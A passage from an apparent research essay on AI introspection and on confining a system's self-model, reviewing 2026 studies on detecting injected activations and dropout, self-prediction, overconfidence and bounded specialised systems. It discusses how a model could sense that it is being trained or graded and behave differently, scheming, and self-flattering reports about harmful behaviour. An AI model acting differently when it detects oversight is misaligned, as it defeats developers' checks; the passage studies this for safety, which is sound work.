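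A model's reports can also understate what it detects. When the researchers removed Gemma's tendency to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. They think training a model to deny having thoughts also suppresses accurate reports.

Injected concepts don't occur in ordinary training, but dropout sometimes does. Dropout switches off random parts of a network's activity during training to make the network more robust, and developers turn it off when people use the system. A model that could detect dropout would have a sign that it was being trained, and no text filter could remove that sign. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They showed each model two sentences, disturbed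 its activity during one of them with dropout or random noise, and asked it which one. Every model reached at least about 80% accuracy once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100%.

When Fornasiere and colleagues instead asked which sentence was about animals, the models still answered at least 95% of the questions correctly across a range of disturbance strengths they could detect, so they weren't simply drawn to the disturbed sentence. When judging a single sentence, no model gave a false alarm more than 12.6% of the time. At the top of the strength range, most models detected dropout at least 66% of the time and noise at least 95.9% of the time.

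Without being shown any examples, two Qwen models also got better at naming which disturbance was present as its strength increased. This worked with the labels "dropout" and "noise", and with synonyms such as "masking" and "jitter", but not with unrelated labels such as "vanilla" and "chocolate". According to their makers' reports, none of the eight models had encountered either disturbance in training. The two Qwen models seem to have connected something in their own activity with words from their training text.

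### Explanations that require less self-knowledge

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think researchers have been too quick to call results like these introspection. They say that to introspect, a model must use information that isn't available from its input, and must represent its own internal states as such instead of merely being affected by them. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number crossed a threshold would detect injections well without monitoring itself in any richer sense.

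They applied the first condition to an earlier experiment in which models received a false claim, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and had to predict which of three levels described how strongly their own internal activity favoured each answer. Llama 3 70B correctly predicted the level for the true answer 46% of the time. A simple classifier that received only numerical codes for "France" and "Rome", with no access to the model's processing of the claim, was correct 50% of the time. In a related experiment, shuffling the labels so that they no longer followed the meaning of the text lowered the models' scores almost to what they would get by always guessing the most common label.

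To test reports of injected thoughts, Singh and colleagues added a case in which they left the model's activity alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had both seemed to detect real injections, but they often reported the obsession as an injection too. Even when given a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt, they couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart, so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

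This objection is a strong reason not to call the ability introspection, but a weaker reason not to worry about it. The cart's controller needs two remembered numbers, whether or not it represents them as its own commands. Similarly, a system could respond to dropout without understanding what dropout is. In the packing example, a cue needs to be right only a little more than 60% of the time.

Unlike the supervisors' checks, dropout never varies during training if developers use it throughout, so the system can't learn from rewards to behave differently without it. Only a system that already had some reason to behave differently after training could use the signal. Many recent developers have stopped using dropout, and those who keep it could leave it on during use, though this would somewhat reduce quality.

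Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) show in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* how little training such a signal requires. They disturbed one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to identify it from the model's activity. Guessing would score 11.1%. Early in the training of Olmo 3 32B, the classifier scored 98.3%, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. In the finished base model, the classifier scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The classifier scored 37.2% even on a network with random weights, although the disturbance was very large, about four times the size of typical activity. The traces of the disturbance therefore came from the network's structure rather than its data, and training gave the model the ability to report them.

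### Whether models know their own tendencies

Noticing a disturbance is very different from knowing how one tends to behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often they would give up a correct answer when a user pushed back. They then scored how well the predictions tracked the real rates across situations, with 1 meaning perfect and 0 meaning no relation.

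| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| The model's own past results | 0.19 |
| Exact test questions, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test questions, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions, other models asked about themselves | 0.35 |

The three frontier models in the study showed no detectable advantage in self-knowledge, with or without extra reasoning. A model predicted its own behaviour no better when asked about itself than when asked about AI agents in general, and other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour better than its own answers did. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. For harmful behaviours, models gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

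So this apparent self-knowledge is largely third-person knowledge of AI assistants, which a model applies to itself with a favourable bias. That is fairly good news for anyone who wants to filter training data, because if models get their self-descriptions from training text about AI, removing that text should remove most of the descriptions.

But models may have more accurate information about what they are about to do than about their general tendencies. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict details of replies they hadn't yet written, such as the fifth word, or which side of an ethical dilemma they would choose after thinking it over. Across four such tasks, models generally predicted their own responses better than other models did, and chance would produce such a difference about 2% of the time. Information about the next few words is much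 like the cart controller's memory of its pending commands, and it could stay just as narrow.

Training can also turn a habit into something a model can describe. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a model with 32 billion parameters to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Each character had preferences, such as how much Gregor Samsa minds a noisy washing machine, but the training data contained only choices. A third of the way through training, the model already chose well, but its descriptions of the preferences had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. By the end the correlation was 0.83, although nobody had trained it to describe anything. Smaller versions of the model never reached a correlation that high.

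The model had learned these preferences for other characters, so the result is not direct evidence about whether it knew what it was. It does show that training can teach a model to state facts that appear nowhere in its training text, just by shaping its behaviour around them. A language model that had learned to be careful only with checked work might eventually describe that policy too.

### What the tested models had already read

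Nearly all the models in these experiments had been trained on a lot of text about AI. The late version of o3 could apply documents about OpenAI's grader to itself partly because its training had already covered ChatGPT, graders and reinforcement learning. Lindsey's prompt explained what an injected thought was. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) describe a model that correctly inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. They call this a minimal example of introspection, but a model trained without any text about language models would have no information about that setting.

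Text or an earlier stage of training may also explain awareness that people might attribute to reward. Fornasiere and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that most long coding episodes already showed awareness of the grader at the start of reinforcement learning, before that stage could have had much effect.

The results therefore don't show that a model without such text would reach the same knowledge. The closest thing to a test is Rubin and colleagues' untrained networks, which contained traces of the disturbance but nothing that could interpret those traces. A better experiment would reward a model like talkie, which learned from text published before 1931, for work that people check only half the time, and then test what it had learned about the checks.

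Talkie might well learn more than a set of separate cues. Old books are full of examiners, inspectors and masters who look over an apprentice's work, so it already has the idea of being judged and could apply that idea to itself. That could give it the vague sense of being graded that Carlsmith thought might be enough for scheming, even if it never worked out that it was a machine. A controller trained only on joint angles and motor commands would have to develop any notion of judgement from scratch, though reward could still teach it to move differently when a supervisor was near.

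## Which tasks a system with a confined self-model can do

Keeping people and AI out of a system's training data, and human judgement out of its reward, prevents the system from learning some tasks it could otherwise have learned. How many depends on which facts about the system would change its best action in each task. If the only facts about itself that matter to a task are ones like its motor strength or thinking speed, the system can do that task just as well without knowing that it is a trained AI.

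### Facts about the system that change its best action

| Task | Facts about the system that matter | Is a confined self-model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Board games | Thinking speed, if there is a clock | Yes |
| Protein structure | None | Yes |
| Weather forecasting | None | Yes |
| Formal proof | Remaining budget, which kinds of step it usually gets right | Yes |
| Robot control | Position, strength, delay, pending commands | Yes, unless people judge or interrupt the work |
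| Long software projects | Success rate on each kind of work, permissions, changes already made | Probably, if automatic tests decide success |
| Asking for help when unsure | Its chance of success compared with the helper's | Yes, if outside code makes the decision |
| Work among other AI agents | Which messages are its own, which agents are copies of it | Doubtful |
| AI research | For some questions, almost everything about its design and training | Only for narrow subtasks |

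The best move in chess depends on the position on the board. In a timed game, the program's speed matters too, because a program that needs ten minutes to find the best move will lose if it has only five. Its skill can also matter, since a program that plays endgames badly should avoid them. But DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and this self-play already teaches it how often it wins from each kind of position, so it doesn't need a separate belief about its weaknesses.

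Proteins and weather are simpler still, because predicting them doesn't change them. Google DeepMind's GraphCast learned to forecast the weather from decades of past records, and its forecasts don't affect whether it rains. Forecasting electricity demand in a heatwave would be more like forecasting a bank run, because people might respond to the forecast by using less.

A software agent needs a record of which files it has changed and what it has permission to do. This information resembles the robot's pending commands. The condition for confinement holds if automatic tests determine whether the program works, but not if a customer does.

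A system that works with other agents can benefit from knowing exactly which one it is. Suppose it makes an error in one step out of ten. An unrelated reviewer catches 80% of these errors, but a copy of the system has the same blind spots and catches only 40%. After 100 steps, the unrelated reviewer leaves two errors and the copy leaves six, so a system that knows which reviewers are its copies will choose better. The program that assigns the work could store this information instead, but the agents would still see one another's messages, which may be about any of them.

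AI research is the hardest case because the system is an example of what is being studied. Speeding up a matrix calculation requires no facts about the system doing it, but working out whether a training method will make the next model more honest requires detailed knowledge of how such models learn. A system could have this knowledge without recognising that it is such a model itself. If it did recognise this, it could also use its own behaviour as evidence.

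### Specialised systems and general models

Protein structure prediction is the best current example of a restricted system doing valuable work. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, learned from protein sequences and known structures, which contain nothing about AI. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a specialised system called EnsembleFold took several first places at this year's CASP, a biennial structure-prediction contest. EnsembleFold runs several prediction engines in parallel, and a separate step then assesses the candidate structures and picks one.

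General models have begun to do similar work. Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, found that coding agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they could not. They were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts, a job EnsembleFold gives to a separate step. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, cites another benchmark, on which general models beat the best automated methods from the early CASP contests. CASP began in 1994, so this is a low standard. Not knowing about AI doesn't yet seem to make a system worse at predicting protein structure.

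General models lead in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he found by working with the company's general model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. The month before, OpenAI released 372 AI-written papers, including one on a faster Fourier transform, which Aaronson (2026) discusses in *The Mathocalypse*.

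First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems with no published solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a program that calls models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, solved nine for $1,888. All five systems ran on general models, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026).

Specialised provers were recently ahead of general models. *PutnamBench* is a set of 672 problems from an American undergraduate competition, written in Lean. In January 2026, according to *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), the specialised Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved 581 of them, while the general model GPT-5 had solved 28 in a short run with ten tool calls. By October, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues had solved 670 with GPT-5.5, as reported in *h1* (2026). Their program gives a general model access to Lean,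 returns the errors and lets it keep trying. Much of the improvement came from these longer attempts rather than from the newer model.

The same program solved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad with GPT-5.6 Sol. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap general model, it solved 50 of 100 research conjectures with known solutions, under a spending limit of about $0.30 per problem. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's specialised prover, also solved 50 of them.

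No prover trained only on formal material seems to have matched the best provers. AlphaProof learned by trying to prove statements in Lean (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025). But it practised on about 80 million problems automatically translated into Lean (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026), so people's choices about which mathematics is interesting shaped its training. Seed-Prover 1.5 also relies on proofs in ordinary language, which it uses to draft an outline in Lean (*Seed-Prover 1.5*, 2025).

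*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) describes an agent that started with only three axioms and one rule of inference. It combined these at random and kept whatever theorems it reached. It then trained on its own successful proofs and added the most useful theorems to its list of possible moves. The agent found tens of thousands of theorems, and some of them helped language models prove others. It works only in propositional logic, which covers "if", "and", "or" and "not" but can't express a statement about all prime numbers.

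Narrow training has done better in geometry. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compares two models of the same size trained on machine-generated geometry problems. One was trained from scratch, and the other had already learned from mathematical datasets. They performed equally well on 50 Olympiad problems, so the earlier training gave no advantage. The full system, which combines several models with a program for geometric deduction, solved 42 of the 50. Its narrow formal language couldn't express 12% of the Olympiad's geometry problems, such as those with inequalities or solid shapes.

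Provers being compared often differ in both specialisation and size, which makes the two effects hard to separate. *ProofGap* (2026) tested three specialised provers with 7 or 8 billion parameters against much larger general models. On single steps from textbook proofs, the specialised provers solved 36% to 40% and the general models 65% to 88%. On whole exercises, two of the five general models did worse than the best specialised prover. *SorryDB* (2026), which uses unfinished proofs from real projects, found that specialised provers did relatively poorly outside competition problems, which they had trained on.

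These results show what a model loses when its training data leaves out human mathematics. Leaving out facts about AI is different, because broad text gives a model definitions, proof ideas and a huge variety of problems, and very little of that concerns language models. A developer could train on mathematical writing and filter out the discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues' filter did little harm to general performance, but their model was far too small to do research mathematics. Applying the same filter to a frontier model would settle whether it harms mathematical ability.

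### Why it helps to know one's own abilities

In a long project, a system's abilities matter even if nothing else about it does. Suppose a project has 20 steps, and the system succeeds at 19 of them 99% of the time but at the other only half the time. Its chance of finishing the project is about 41%. A person has time to take over one step. If the system hands over the hard one, the chance rises to 83%, but if it picks a step at random, the chance rises to only about 44%.

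Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, measured the monetary value of a model's knowledge of its own abilities. They offered each model a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that the model could complete about half. On average, a model that accepts every contract or none earns nothing, while one that knows exactly which contracts it can complete earns 50 cents per contract offered.

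Every model was overconfident. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their inflated estimates, so better estimates would have earned them more. Some, including the Claude Sonnet models, learned from their failures and accepted fewer contracts. But in a separate test on longer tasks, the Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked.

Tests from 2026 found the same bias, mostly in models weaker than the best available now. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent that judged its own finished work expected to have succeeded 77% of the time, but had succeeded only 22% of the time. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted their success before starting. On one benchmark, the small model Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success by 38 percentage points, and the larger GLM-5.2 by 13. There are also some signs of better judgement. Anthropic reports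 that when Claude found a new result while working on the Riemann hypothesis, before the full proof, it recommended that a human number theorist check the work.

A system can do all of this without knowing what it is. An outside module can often supply the estimates, much as an externalized body model supplies the length of an arm.

For formal proof, the ideal module is Lean, which can check any proof. If the model in Moalla and colleagues' program wrongly treats a proof as finished, it gets an error message and continues. One successful attempt went through 1,123 rounds of failure and revision. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2026), an elaborate agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A basic agent that only alternated between a language model and Lean solved the same nine, but cost more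 to run on the hardest ones. So reliable checking can make up for a good deal of poor self-assessment, if there is money for the extra attempts.

Most tasks have no perfect checker, but a record of past results can help. AlphaFold gives each prediction a confidence score, which isn't a probability. In *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026) fitted a curve that turns its scores for where two proteins touch into reliable probabilities that the prediction is good enough, without changing AlphaFold. For the software project, a table of past successes on each kind of step could serve the same purpose, and ordinary code could use it to decide when to call a person, without giving the model the numbers. This might work better than asking the model, since Blandfort and Pawar found that other models predicted a model's behaviour better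 than the model itself did.

New kinds of work are harder because there is no record of them. Judging whether a plan for an unfamiliar program will succeed takes nearly as much skill as writing the program. The module would then have to be another capable AI, and its designers would have to decide what information about itself that AI may have. A carelessly designed module could also reveal to the system that someone is grading it, for example by reporting that "12 of your last 40 attempts passed". Reporting that "steps of this kind pass 30% of the time" is safer, although it still suggests that someone is recording results.

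Keeping these estimates outside the system also has a safety benefit. Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent carrying out a cyberattack is more dangerous if it can predict which actions will fail, because failures lead to detection. A module that covers only assigned tasks wouldn't give a system that ability.

### Whether restricted systems would be useful enough

In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz makes a detailed case for systems that are strong in the abilities a task needs and weak in the ones that would make them dangerous. One example is a laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs. It has to understand the scientific literature, search through possible chemicals, and design and run tests on tissue. It must not be good at modelling human psychology, or know enough about computers to copy itself elsewhere. Of its tasks, only running the tests requires much of a self-model,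 and that self-model could be limited to the equipment.

Mateusz cites AlphaFold as proof that such systems can be valuable. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes a newer example, ESMFold2, which generated an open atlas that greatly enlarged the known range of proteins. If a restricted system delivered enough of the benefits expected from general AI, companies and governments would have less reason to race towards the riskier kind, even if the restricted system couldn't match general AI at everything. Some defenders also argue that a sandbox reduces performance so little that even selfish developers would use one.

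Part of this case is out of date. In early 2025, a model could answer PhD-level questions and still play noughts and crosses badly, which Mateusz took as a sign that AI might stay narrow partly by default. General models now excel at mathematics and are learning to predict how proteins fold, so developers would have to keep AI narrow deliberately.

Critics reply that the main danger is that another developer will build an unrestricted system the following year. A STEM AI that knows nothing about people can't persuade that developer to stop or help to negotiate a treaty. It also can't help with alignment research, as Hubinger noted. Mateusz excludes that field too, arguing that nobody understands it well enough to reliably limit what a system does there. Subtasks that people can check would still be possible.

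A restricted system's discoveries could also help the unrestricted developer. For example, a faster way to multiply matrices would speed up everyone's training runs. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who expects the methods behind that proof to work on anything one can definitely test, including how to "make AI better at making AI". If he is right, a system could speed up AI development considerably without learning that it is an AI.

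The claim that a sandbox sacrifices little usefulness also fails in fields that involve people. A medicine's success, unlike a protein's shape, depends on human habits, such as whether patients keep taking it. Even formal mathematics has this problem. Moalla and colleagues' program disproved a version of the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians had already proved, because the Lean translation had left out a condition. Lean accepts such a disproof as correct, so a system can recognise the mistake in the statement only if it knows what mathematicians meant.

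The critics are right that a restricted system's usefulness wouldn't end the race. Defenders can argue more modestly that a government that banned unrestricted AI would give up less if work such as drug discovery could continue without it. Specialised systems for protein structure already exist. In mathematics, a ban today would mean giving up the systems behind most of this year's best results, unless a model trained without text about AI could match them.
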